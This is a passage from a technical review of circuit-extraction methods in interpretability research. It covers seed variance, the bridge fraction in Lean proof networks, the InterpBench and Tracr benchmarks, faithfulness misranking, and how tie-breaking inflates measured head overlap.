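He and colleagues repeated the experiment on indirect-object identification, using OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models of nearly the same design, trained identically except for the seed. All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time.

For each pair of prompts with different answers, the researchers copied the output of some attention heads from one prompt to the other, at the last token only. They tested every head individually and every pair of heads in each model. This method finds the heads that deliver the answer but leaves out those that act earlier in the sentence, so the resulting sets are much smaller than Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads.

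At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the five seed models needed two, so the difference is larger than the variation between seeds. The five models also differed from GPT-2 small in their training data and slightly in how they calculate attention, so the extra head can't be attributed to any one of these differences. There is also only one GPT-2 small, and if exactly one of six interchangeable models differed from the rest, it would be GPT-2 small one time in six. At a 95% threshold, some of the seed models also needed three heads.

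Most developers release only one training run of each model size, so comparisons between published models usually can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. He and colleagues studied how three models from the Qwen2.5 family recall capital cities. The models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters needed exactly three attention heads, and the one with 1.5 billion needed two. A researcher who compared only the two smaller models might conclude that larger models use simpler circuits, and might conclude the opposite from the two larger ones. The pattern may just be variation between seeds.

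### Seed spread as the yardstick

A difference between architectures should count only when it exceeds the spread between seeds of the same architecture. Researchers should keep every run that learned the task in the analysis. Analysing only the best run hides this spread and favours architectures whose results vary more, since their best run tends to be unusually good.

The parity networks, whose circuits averaged 2.7 units with a standard deviation of 0.53, show roughly how many seeds this takes. If two architectures both varied this much, a standard t-test at the 5% level with three seeds each would find an observed difference significant only if it was at least about 1.2 units. With five seeds each, the threshold would fall to about 0.8. A comparison with three seeds each could therefore miss a real difference of one unit, which is more than a third of the average circuit.

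When the outcome is a type of mechanism, such as Clock or Pizza, comparing architectures means comparing the share of seeds that learn each type. Estimating these shares requires training more than one network of each architecture.

Sheng and Fu used three seeds per level of sparsity. Suppose every sparse network had a smaller circuit than every dense one. There are 20 ways to label six networks as sparse or dense with three in each group, and two of them separate the sizes completely, so chance alone would produce a complete separation 10% of the time. With a fourth seed in each group, the figure would fall to about 3%.

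## Changing the training data while the rules stay fixed

Researchers can also train one architecture on different data and compare the resulting networks. Sheng and Fu kept the proof rules the same but varied the formats of the proof problems and which of the nine tasks a network learned before reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a network writes its own answers, and training makes the answers that earn a reward more likely. Supervised training instead makes a supplied correct answer more likely, even if the network would never have written it.

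### The training arms

The baseline is a narrow distribution of formats. A moderately expanded distribution adds problems with many distractors, problems that put the goal first and problems with long names. An extensively expanded distribution also includes compact and relabelled formats.

For each of the two wider distributions, Sheng and Fu trained three kinds of supervised network as starting points for reinforcement learning. Curriculum networks learned simple tasks first, then all nine. Atomic-only networks learned just the four atomic tasks, and composition-only networks just the five compositional ones. All then received the same reinforcement learning on compositional problems. There were five sparsity levels and three seeds for each combination, making 90 networks in total.

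| Formats | Starting network | Compositional accuracy before | Compositional accuracy after | Atomic accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Curriculum | 43.83% | 68.47% | 79.7% |
| Moderate | Atomic-only | – | 4.27% | 62.0% |
| Moderate | Composition-only | 36.36% | 50.56% | 3.7% |
| Extensive | Curriculum | 46.73% | 78.00% | 75.6% |
| Extensive | Atomic-only | – | 5.59% | 56.7% |
| Extensive | Composition-only | 39.69% | 57.80% | 2.8% |

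The last column follows from Sheng and Fu's averages over all nine tasks and over the five compositional ones. Sheng and Fu report no compositional scores for the atomic-only networks before reinforcement learning, but those networks finished with 4.27 and 5.59 points, so they can't have gained more than that.

Curriculum networks gained the most, 24.64 and 31.27 points. Composition-only networks gained 14.20 and 18.11 points from a lower start, even though all their supervised training was on compositional tasks. Training on atomic tasks therefore seems to help with compositional ones. Composition-only networks also solved almost no atomic problems, perhaps because they were trained only on longer proofs.

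The atomic-only networks' failure probably has to do with how the rewards work. For each prompt, the training method compares eight answers from the network and favours those that did better than the group's average. If all eight are wrong, there is nothing to favour. A network that writes the correct proof with probability $p$ gets at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

For $p = 0.001$, that is about one prompt in 125. An atomic-only network has never seen `And.intro` inside `Or.inl`, so its chance of writing the full line may be very small. These networks were also weak at atomic problems, solving only 55% of them on the moderate distribution and 50% on the extensive one before reinforcement learning.

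The starting points rank in the same order with narrow data, so the curriculum start's advantage doesn't depend on the wider formats. After reinforcement learning, average accuracy on all nine tasks across the dense and 75%-sparse networks was 95.8% from a curriculum start, 45.5% from a composition-only start and 42.9% from an atomic-only start.

### Bridge fraction

Sheng and Fu then asked whether networks that gained more on compositional tasks also used more components specific to those tasks. For a compositional task $t$ with circuit $C_t$ and atomic circuits $C_t^{(i)}$, they define

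$$\mathrm{BridgeFrac}(t) = \frac{|C_t \setminus \bigcup_i C_t^{(i)}|}{|C_t|}$$

The bridge fraction is the share of the compositional circuit that lies outside all of its atomic circuits. Suppose the AND circuit contains components 1 to 5, the OR-L circuit contains 4 to 7, and the AND-OR circuit contains 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Components 8, 9 and 10 are the bridge components, so the fraction is 3/8, or 0.375. If the AND circuit also contained 8 and 9, the fraction would drop to 1/8 without any change to the AND-OR circuit.

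The bridge fraction of the core circuits, averaged over the five compositional tasks, was 0.343 for curriculum networks with moderate formats and 0.161 for those with extensive formats. It was at most 0.054 in the other four groups. The two groups with the largest bridge fractions also had the largest gains.

With six groups, this match would occur by chance one time in 15. The two curriculum groups also go against the association, since the extensive group gained more but had less than half the bridge fraction of the other. Sheng and Fu therefore call the association a directional pattern, not a measured effect size. Plotting gain against bridge fraction for the 15 networks within each group would be a stronger test and would require no new training. Adding supervised groups with different proportions of compositional examples would fill in the range between the existing groups.

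Circuit size could produce part of the pattern, because larger atomic circuits leave fewer components that could be bridges. If the two atomic circuits were random sets that each contained a share $a$ of all components, the expected bridge fraction would be $(1-a)^2$. On the compositional tasks, the core circuits of curriculum networks contained 51% and 67% of the candidate components, compared with 71% to 78% in the other groups. Using these shares as a rough stand-in for $a$ gives expected bridge fractions of 0.24 and 0.11 for the curriculum networks and 0.05 to 0.08 for the rest. The measured values are further apart than that, so size may be only part of the explanation. A baseline of random circuits with the same sizes would show how much of the difference size accounts for.

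The circuits from the weaker networks are also hard to interpret. An atomic-only network solves about 5% of compositional problems, so almost any set of components preserves its compositional accuracy. The atomic circuits of composition-only networks are hard to interpret for the same reason. A low bridge fraction in these groups is therefore poor evidence that the networks reuse atomic mechanisms.

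### Ablating the bridge components

Sheng and Fu tested whether the bridge components matter by mean-ablating them in four networks from one seed. They used 200 examples per task and gave each network the correct earlier tokens at every step. The table shows the percentage of compositional answers that were fully correct before and after the ablation.

| Task | Dense, after reinforcement | 75% sparse, after reinforcement | Dense, supervised | 75% sparse, supervised |
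|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND-OR | 53.5 → 53.5 | 100 → 93.0 | 53.5 → 53.5 | 85.5 → 85.5 |
| OR-AND | 99.0 → 77.0 | 99.5 → 94.0 | 100 → 62.0 | 99.5 → 98.5 |
| AND-OR-AND | 53.5 → 4.5 | 99.0 → 46.0 | 53.5 → 36.0 | 85.0 → 84.5 |
| NESTED-AND | 99.5 → 99.0 | 99.5 → 40.5 | 99.5 → 0 | 99.5 → 0 |
| NESTED-OR | 30.0 → 30.0 | 97.5 → 29.5 | 30.5 → 30.0 | 70.0 → 70.0 |

Accuracy fell by at least 5.5 points in 11 of the 20 cells, fell by a point or less in four, and did not change in five. Sheng and Fu's main result comes from the sparse network after reinforcement learning, the only one of the four networks in which the ablation clearly reduced accuracy on every task.

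Atomic accuracy stayed at or above 97.5% in all 20 cells, but this is largely due to how bridge components are defined. They lie outside the atomic circuits, which Sheng and Fu chose because those circuits preserve atomic accuracy when the other components are ablated. The drop in compositional accuracy is more informative.

Some ablations caused no drop in accuracy even though they removed very large sets of components. Core circuits draw on 81,920 candidate components (2,048 attention channels and 8,192 MLP neurons in each of eight layers). In the dense network after reinforcement learning, 53,950 of these, about two-thirds, were bridge components for AND-OR. Ablating all of them caused no drop, leaving accuracy at 53.5%. The network either didn't need them or had other components that could take over. The extraction method ranks candidate circuits by accuracy and uses size only to break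 ties, so unneeded components can stay in. A high bridge fraction therefore does not by itself show that a network depends on those components to combine rules.

Sheng and Fu also compared bridge components with an equal number of other components of the same type and layer, with similar selection scores. In the sparse network after reinforcement learning, ablating 3,102 bridge components left AND-OR accuracy at about 97%. Ablating 3,102 of the other components reduced it to between 1% and 8.5%, and reduced accuracy on the atomic tasks to 25% or less. The other components therefore mattered more for AND-OR, but they also mattered for the atomic tasks.

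To compare the two kinds of damage, Sheng and Fu compute a selectivity score for each ablation:

$$S = \Delta_C - \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_{A_1}+\Delta_{A_2})$$

Here $\Delta_C$ is the drop in compositional accuracy, and $\Delta_{A_1}$ and $\Delta_{A_2}$ are the drops on the two atomic tasks. The difference is the score for the bridge components minus the score for the other components. With the strictest matching, it was clearly positive in 15 of the 20 cells, clearly negative in two and uncertain in three.

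The difference can be positive even when the bridge components have no effect. The dense network after reinforcement learning solved only 30% of NESTED-OR problems but nearly all atomic ones. An ablation that destroys both abilities lowers its accuracy by 30 points on the compositional task and about 100 on the atomic tasks, so $S$ is −70. An ablation with no effect has an $S$ of 0, so the difference between the two is +70, as Sheng and Fu report for this cell. In seven of the 15 positive cells, ablating the full bridge set changed compositional accuracy by half a point or less. The raw accuracies therefore better indicate whether bridge components matter.

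None of the ablated networks comes from the two groups with high bridge fractions. The reinforcement-trained pair were trained on narrow data, and the supervised pair were trained on moderate data but without reinforcement learning. Repeating the ablation on curriculum networks from both wider distributions would directly test the components behind the bridge fractions of 0.343 and 0.161.

### Is the breadth of the data responsible?

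Sheng and Fu argue that differences between the training distributions "reflect training-distribution breadth rather than a change in the task". This claim applies to comparisons between distributions with the same kind of start, such as 0.343 against 0.161. It doesn't apply to the larger differences between kinds of start, because those networks learned different sets of tasks. Keeping the rules fixed rules out a change in the task, but several other things change along with breadth.

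The amount of practice on each format differs between runs because every supervised run had the same 5-billion-token budget. If the narrow distribution counts as one format and all formats have equal shares, each format gets 5 billion tokens in the narrow run, 1.25 billion in the moderate run and about 0.83 billion in the extensive run. Long names and extra distractors also take up more tokens, so the same budget covers fewer examples. This affects every comparison between distributions. An extra run of 20 billion tokens on the moderate distribution would give each format as much practice as in the narrow run. Any differences that disappeared would have been due to lack of practice.

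The test examples may also differ. Sheng and Fu's standard evaluation tests each family of networks on its corresponding distribution, so networks trained on more formats may also be tested on more formats. Averaged over sparsity levels, supervised accuracy was 67.2% for the narrow family and 58.2% for both wider ones. After reinforcement learning, the averages were 96.3% for the narrow family and 73.5% and 77.0% for the wider ones. Harder tests could explain some of the gap. Testing all the networks and extracting all the circuits on the same narrow examples would remove this problem without any new training.

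Differences in accuracy mainly affect the comparison of bridge fractions between starts. Curriculum networks may have more bridge components because of how they started or because they solve more compositional problems. With moderate formats, their accuracy rises from 43.83% to 68.47% during reinforcement learning, so at some point it passes the 50.56% that composition-only networks reach at the end. A checkpoint saved at that point would allow a comparison at equal compositional accuracy, although the composition-only networks would still fail the atomic tasks.

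The curriculum start also combines two choices, since these networks are trained on both kinds of task, with the simple ones first. An arm that mixes all nine tasks from the beginning would show whether the order matters.

The switch from RMSNorm to LayerNorm affects both the measured gains and any comparison of circuits before and after reinforcement learning. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the average of a layer's activity, so the gain of 24.64 points combines the effects of the rewards and the new normalisation. The two stages in the ablation table also differ in their training distribution. A run that kept RMSNorm and used the same data at both stages would isolate the effect of the rewards.

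### Separating the training stages in other studies

Other researchers have used generated tasks to compare what supervised and reinforcement learning contribute to a model's ability to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented string-transforming functions that could not have appeared in a language model's earlier training data. After the model had learned the individual functions, reinforcement learning on simple combinations taught it to solve new ones, including some with more functions than in training, whereas supervised training on the same data did not. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on individual functions alone also did not teach the model to combine them.

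The Lean results seem to conflict with this, since the atomic-only networks received rewards for correct combinations and still barely learned to produce them. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar failure with chains of arithmetic problems. When supervised training included two-part chains, reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five parts. When supervised training included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. The paper says this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

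The difference may depend on whether a model can already produce a correct combination occasionally. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) trained small models on generated arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could already solve occasionally, reliably extended what they could solve within 128 attempts. The atomic-only Lean networks may have started too far below this level of occasional success.

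Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied the surface form of the training data. Their generator can present the same calculation as a problem about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They changed how often a second setting appeared in the initial training but kept the reinforcement learning the same, with half of its problems in that setting. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the initial data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to it. With 1%, all of it two-operation problems, the models learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. Moving 1% of the data to the second setting hardly reduces practice on the familiar one, so this comparison largely avoids the dilution in the Lean study.

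Findings also conflict on whether training on combinations teaches the individual skills. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used string functions like Yuan and colleagues' and found that reinforcement learning on combinations matched direct training on the individual functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on combined tasks transfers back to individual skills. By contrast, networks trained only on compositions in the Lean study solved less than 4% of atomic problems.

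Kong and colleagues also varied how much the supervised and reinforcement learning data overlapped. Models did best on new combinations when supervised training included every function in at least one combination and reinforcement learning then used different combinations. The Lean study uses the same five compositional tasks in both stages of its curriculum arm, so we can't tell whether the model learned to combine rules or got better at five familiar patterns. Leaving NESTED-OR out of supervised training but including it in reinforcement learning would help to distinguish the two. Another arm could add 1% of compositional examples to the atomic-only data, to test whether a little exposure is enough for reinforcement learning to work and whether bridge components then appear.

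## Testing the extraction method on models whose circuit is known

With a generator, researchers know the rules of a task but not how a trained network follows them. When they extract a circuit from one of Sheng and Fu's Lean networks, they have no known circuit to check it against, so extraction errors can look like differences between networks. Suppose two networks contain the same circuit of 100 components, and the method finds a random 80 of them in each. The two lists will share about 64 of the 96 distinct components they contain, an overlap of 0.67. Sheng and Fu's repeated extractions from one network test whether a method gives consistent results, but they can't detect a mistake it makes every time.

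Circuits worked out by hand are a weak standard for testing extraction methods. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) checked the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small by replacing the output of one component at a time with its output on another sentence. Components in the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for the rest, and some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. These averages leave out the first MLP layer, which changed the answer 99.9% of the time but isn't in the circuit because Wang and colleagues didn't study it. A more reliable standard requires a network built around a circuit that the researcher has chosen.

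### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that selects some positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

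One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input `x a c x`, the program gives:

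| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first builds a graph of these operations and lists the values each one can take. It translates each operation into an MLP or attention block, assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on, and reserves separate space for each variable. Finally, it writes the weight matrices. At each position, the compiled network keeps a list of 14 numbers that every layer can read and add to. Twelve describe the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`.

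The network has four layers, because Tracr always alternates attention and MLP layers and starts with attention. The first attention layer does nothing, the first MLP layer computes `is_x`, the second attention layer computes the average, and the last MLP layer does nothing. A correct extraction method should therefore keep the two middle layers and reject the other two.

Compiled networks are an easy test because most of their weights and activations are exactly zero and no two variables share dimensions. Lindner and colleagues accept that their networks aren't necessarily realistic, though they argue that training could in principle produce such weights. A method tuned on compiled networks may do worse on ordinary ones.

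### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues used compiled networks as templates for more natural ones. They matched each part of a compiled network to a part of a new transformer, then trained the transformer with interchange interventions, which apply the same activation patch to the matching parts of both networks. The transformer was trained to give the same output as the compiled network.

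Suppose the first input is `x a c x` and the second, which supplies the patch, is `a x x a`. Replacing `is_x` in the compiled network changes the marks to 0, 1, 1, 0, so the output becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The new network should also give this output when the activity of its first MLP layer is replaced with that layer's activity on the second input. It can do so for many pairs of inputs only if this layer carries the information in `is_x`.

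However, the rest of the network could still take part in the computation. Gupta and colleagues describe a network that computes 3x + 2 with three parts, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The network can answer every input correctly and pass every intervention on the circuit part even when the other two parts affect the output, for example if one adds x and the other subtracts it.

Strict Interchange Intervention Training replaces the activity of a part outside the circuit and penalises any change from the correct answer. If two such parts cancelled each other's effects, replacing only one would change the answer, so training discourages this arrangement. A third term in the training loss keeps the network accurate when no activity is replaced.

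InterpBench contains 86 networks trained in this way. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified indirect-object circuit. Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the program-based networks in detail. Patching any single component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of answers, and usually none.

The circuits are less cleanly separated when all the components outside them are mean-ablated at once. Accuracy then fell below 90% on 7 of the 14 classification tasks, and to 63% on the worst. On the task of calculating the fraction of "x" tokens, where an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.05 of the right value, accuracy fell to zero. Even with a tolerance of 0.25, which is large for a fraction between 0 and 1, it was only 84%.

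Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many components together puts the network into states it never normally reaches. The components outside the circuit may also compensate for each other, because training replaced only one of them at a time. When training the 69 networks they added later, Gupta and colleagues replaced a random half of these components together to discourage this.

This result matters for any method that selects circuits by their accuracy under ablation, as Sheng and Fu sometimes do. Gupta and colleagues' built-in circuit can score badly on that measure, which can push the search to add components that don't belong to the circuit.

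### Which methods recover the circuit

Gupta and colleagues tested five extraction methods on the 16 networks. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose ablation has little effect. The other four are variants of subnetwork probing (SP) and edge attribution patching (EAP). SP learns which components or connections to keep. EAP estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes in activity. EAP-IG averages gradients over several steps to make this estimate more accurate.

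The measure of recovery was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect recovery gives 1. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods.

| Method | Chance that ACDC has the higher recovery score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SP on components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| SP on connections | 54% | 0.028 |
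| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.099 |

The second column gives the probability that a randomly chosen score from ACDC's 16 is better than a randomly chosen score from the other method. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits found by hand, hadn't shown a difference between ACDC and SP. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but failing to find a difference with 16 networks doesn't establish that the two are equal.

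EAP and SP may have scored low partly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had kept training until the networks passed every intervention test. Both methods depend on gradients, so they might do better on ordinary networks.

### High scores for the wrong connections

When the circuit is unknown, researchers usually choose between candidate circuits by faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this picks the better one in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). They ran four methods (ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and SP on connections) with 30 seeds each on ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in ordinarily trained models, including indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. This gave 1,680 circuits, each with as many connections as its task's reference circuit (or as many heads, for one task).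 For the InterpBench tasks, the reference was the built-in circuit.

Geng and colleagues scored each circuit on faithfulness and agreement. Their main faithfulness score compares the probabilities that the circuit and the full model give to every possible answer, using 100 prompts. Agreement is the share of answers on another 100 prompts that are the same for the circuit and the model. To measure agreement, they always replace the activity of the parts outside the circuit with their activity from other prompts, which is called resampling. Faithfulness "misranks" two circuits if it gives the better score to the one with lower agreement.

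Geng and colleagues first tested faithfulness without any search, by replacing connections in a reference circuit with others. On a task of swapping neighbouring items in a list, the built-in circuit agreed with the model on 99.9% of answers, but agreement averaged 10.8% after three-quarters of its connections were replaced. Yet all 30 altered circuits scored higher than the original when faithfulness was calculated with zero ablation, while none did with mean ablation or resampling. Gupta and colleagues had already found that zero ablation makes some components outside the built-in circuits look important, so this result seems to be stronger evidence against zero ablation than against faithfulness scores in general.

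The circuits from the four extraction methods gave milder results. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked between 2.5% and 16.2% of InterpBench pairs, depending on the method, and between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs from the ordinary models. But the median loss of agreement was only 0.11 percentage points on InterpBench and 0.67 on the ordinary models. Of the 1,310 misranked InterpBench pairs, two involved a loss of five points or more.

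Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to the replaced activity, which changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. They selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. This supports their explanation, although they acknowledge that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't have computed on its own.

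A circuit can also match a model's answers without recovering its mechanism, as Geng and colleagues accept. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits from EAP-IG had average agreement with the model at least as high as that of the circuit Gupta and colleagues built in. When the task was to reverse a sequence, the extracted circuits scored 100%, compared with 97.8% for the built-in circuit, so they must have contained different connections. Researchers who had only the agreement scores would choose the extracted circuit over the built-in one.

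Counting the correct connections a method finds would test it more directly, but the result depends on which connections researchers treat as correct. For one task, the InterpBench graph lists 30 connections. Geng and colleagues had to include 587 to reproduce the built-in circuit's behaviour, because each component also sends its output to parts that the graph doesn't link it to.

### Different networks, same program

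Researchers can also use built-in programs to test methods that compare two networks without extracting a full explanation of either. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. They then used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 networks for each program, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

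Their test measures how well a linear transformation can convert one network's internal activity into another's. It takes a network from each of two groups and compares each with a second network from its own group. If both groups follow the same program, a network should be closer to its own group only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

$$1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of comparisons in which the networks from the first and second groups are closer to their own group. If both shares are 0.5, congruity is 1. If every network is closer to its own group, congruity is 0.

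Congruity was high for networks that followed the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The test therefore separated sorting from counting almost perfectly, while different sorting programs appeared partly alike. Whether two sorting programs count as one mechanism depends on the level of detail at which they are compared, as in the dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

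For models with no built-in program, Sun and Toneva have to make the groups themselves by altering components outside an already identified circuit, so an error in that circuit can affect the comparison. They used published circuits for indirect-object identification to compare two GPT-2 models with several Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This matches earlier reports that the families use different circuits, but the families also differ in training data and design, and either could make their internal activity less similar.

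### The objection that built-in circuits are too tidy

InterpBench networks are small and each performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many tasks using overlapping parts of its network. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the benchmark is still useful as a "worst-case analysis", because a method that can't recover an accurate circuit from these networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

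Two results suggest that strictly trained networks are more realistic than compiled ones. In one comparison, the weight distribution of a strictly trained network had a divergence of 0.16 from that of an ordinarily trained network, against 6.87 for a compiled one. ACDC also recovered the circuit less well from strictly trained networks than from compiled ones on most tasks. But similar weight distributions don't imply a similar organisation. Strict training includes a loss term that pushes the effect of every component outside the circuit towards zero, and ordinary training doesn't.

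The reply is stronger when a method fails than when it succeeds, because a method that recovers a tidy circuit may still fail on an untidy one. Geng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs from ordinary models under resampling, compared with 8.7% from InterpBench, although the tasks and circuits also differed. Even a failure can mislead if it comes from a peculiarity of the benchmark, such as its small gradients.

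Comparing networks also requires an extraction method that works equally well on both. If it recovered 90% of the true circuit from sparse networks but only 60% from dense ones, the extracted circuits would differ even if both kinds of network used the same parts. Researchers could test this by training dense and 75%-sparse networks around the same built-in circuit for a Lean task, then running each extraction method on both. Any difference in recovery would indicate how much of the difference between Sheng and Fu's dense and sparse circuits could come from the method.

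## Measuring how much two circuits overlap

Even when an extraction method works equally well on two networks, researchers still have to decide how to compare the circuits it finds. Sheng and Fu's main comparison was between a dense network and a 75%-sparse one, both trained from the same seed and then by reinforcement learning. The two circuits seemed to share most of their top attention heads, but no longer did after Sheng and Fu changed how their program ordered heads with equal scores.

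### Three kinds of extracted circuit

Sheng and Fu's core circuits, support graphs and pruning graphs differ in which components they can contain and in how the program selects them.

The core circuit is the most compact and contains only MLP neurons and attention-output channels, the individual numbers that the attention heads produce. An optimiser learns a score between 0 and 1 for each component, and the program mean-ablates those that score below 0.5. Sheng and Fu keep the version that most often reproduces the correct proof line.

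The extended support graph comes from the same kind of search over more types of component. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with "keys" from earlier positions to determine where to attend, then copies information called "values". The graph includes the queries, keys and values, along with the components that read information into each layer and write it back out.

To find the fixed-loss pruning graph, the optimiser ranks the same wider range of components by importance. Sheng and Fu then test circuits made of the highest-ranked components and keep the smallest one whose prediction loss stays within a set limit. Because this loss depends on how much probability the network gives to the correct tokens, a pruning graph has to preserve some of the network's confidence, whereas a core circuit can pass with only a slight preference for the right answer.

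Because of these differences, Sheng and Fu compare each object only with the same kind of object from the other network.

### Two lists and one formula

Sheng and Fu compare two features of these graphs. The first is groups of connections, sorted by layer, by the type of component at each end, and by how each end relates to the circuits for the atomic tasks. One group might contain all the connections in layer 5 that run from value components shared with the AND circuit to write components found only in the AND-OR circuit. Two networks can therefore share a group without sharing any individual connection. An error in the AND circuit could move a connection into a different group.

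The second feature is the set of attention heads that the selected connections pass through. The program counts these connections for each head and ranks the heads by count.

Each comparison uses the top ten entries from each network. If two full lists share $s$ entries, they contain $20-s$ different entries in total, so the Jaccard overlap is

$$J = \frac{s}{20-s}$$

Eight shared entries give an overlap of 8/12, or about 0.67, while five give 5/15, or about 0.33. An overlap of 0.163 means about 2.8 shared entries.

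Sheng and Fu average the overlap over 16 combinations of task and extracted object, using prompts that both networks solve. They repeat this for 16 near misses, where at least one network fails but the output is close to correct.

### How ties create agreement

The average head overlap was 0.666 on solved prompts, or about eight shared heads out of ten, and 0.554 on near misses. But a head's score is a count, and many heads tie. When the last places on the list fell within a group of tied heads, the program filled them in the order it stored the heads, which was the same for both networks.

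When Sheng and Fu used the same graphs and scores but chose at random among tied heads instead, the overlap fell to 0.028 on solved prompts and 0.027 on near misses.

Suppose, for example, that each network has two heads with high counts, a different two in each, and that the same 120 heads tie for third place in both. The program fills the remaining eight places in each top-ten list with the first eight tied heads in storage order, so the lists share those eight and their overlap is 0.67. If it instead chose eight tied heads at random for each network, the lists would share about half a head on average, and the overlap would average about 0.03.

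In this example, the same 120 heads are tied in both networks. If all 120 were in one layer, a researcher could fairly report that both circuits use that layer. But the counts give no reason to pick out any particular eight of them.

Standard statistical checks did not reveal the effect of the tie-breaking rule. The overlap of 0.666 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.586 to 0.748, but this interval came from resampling the 16 combinations, which leaves the rule in place. Random lists drawn from the heads that had appeared in any top ten overlapped by only 0.199 on average. A second baseline, which favoured heads with more connections, gave 0.250. Neither baseline filled tied places in a fixed order, so neither could reproduce the agreement that this order creates.

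A very small p-value rules out random selection, but it doesn't rule out an overlap caused by a shared storage order. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), a study of how instruction tuning changes a language model, also found an overlap of 0.67, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen model. It calculates the exact probability that two random lists would overlap this much as 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. For the Lean networks, the same calculation gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ for eight shared heads in two lists of ten drawn from 1,024.

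Researchers who evaluate recommender systems face a similar problem. *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (2026) explains that when a system gives the correct item the same score as several wrong ones, the correct item's rank may depend on its position in the original list. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) measured this effect on Amazon and MovieLens data. For results with many ties, changing only the tie-breaking rule shifted NDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, by roughly 0.55 to 0.68.

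That study broke ties with a hash, which gives a fixed but scrambled order. Comparing circuits requires breaking ties independently in each network, because using the same hash for both would again select the same tied heads. Researchers should then average the overlap over many random draws.

### Head numbers and measured effects

Even without ties, a head's number may not identify its counterpart in another network, so head 5 in one might have the same function as head 90 in another. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that an attention layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so reordering them doesn't change its output. Head numbers are more comparable between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, because tuning starts from the base model's weights.

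High overlap between networks trained from different seeds is therefore suspicious. Sheng and Fu compared three pairs of 90%-sparse networks that differed only in seed and found an average head overlap of 0.953, compared with 0.563 for dense networks. They broke ties by the fixed storage order and don't report these comparisons with random tie-breaking. Ties seem a likelier explanation than heads with the same numbers independently learning the same jobs in three training runs.

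*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* avoids the numbering problem by comparing the heads' attention patterns, so it can identify heads that behave similarly wherever they are in the layer.

Sheng and Fu also ranked the heads by their measured effects instead of their connection counts, using a dense and a 75%-sparse network from another seed. For each of the nine tasks, they mean-ablated each of the 1,024 heads in turn and recorded the change in loss. They then repeated the test, patching in each head's activity from a different prompt instead of ablating it. With either intervention, the top ten heads in the two networks had an average overlap of 0.00585.

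A separate attribution method gave the same figure. Sheng and Fu adapted EAP-IG to estimate each weight's contribution, then added these up within each head. The resulting scores had no ties at tenth place for any task in either network. To check the estimates, they set the 10,000 highest-ranked weights to zero, which increased the loss more than zeroing comparable random weights in 16 of 18 cases.

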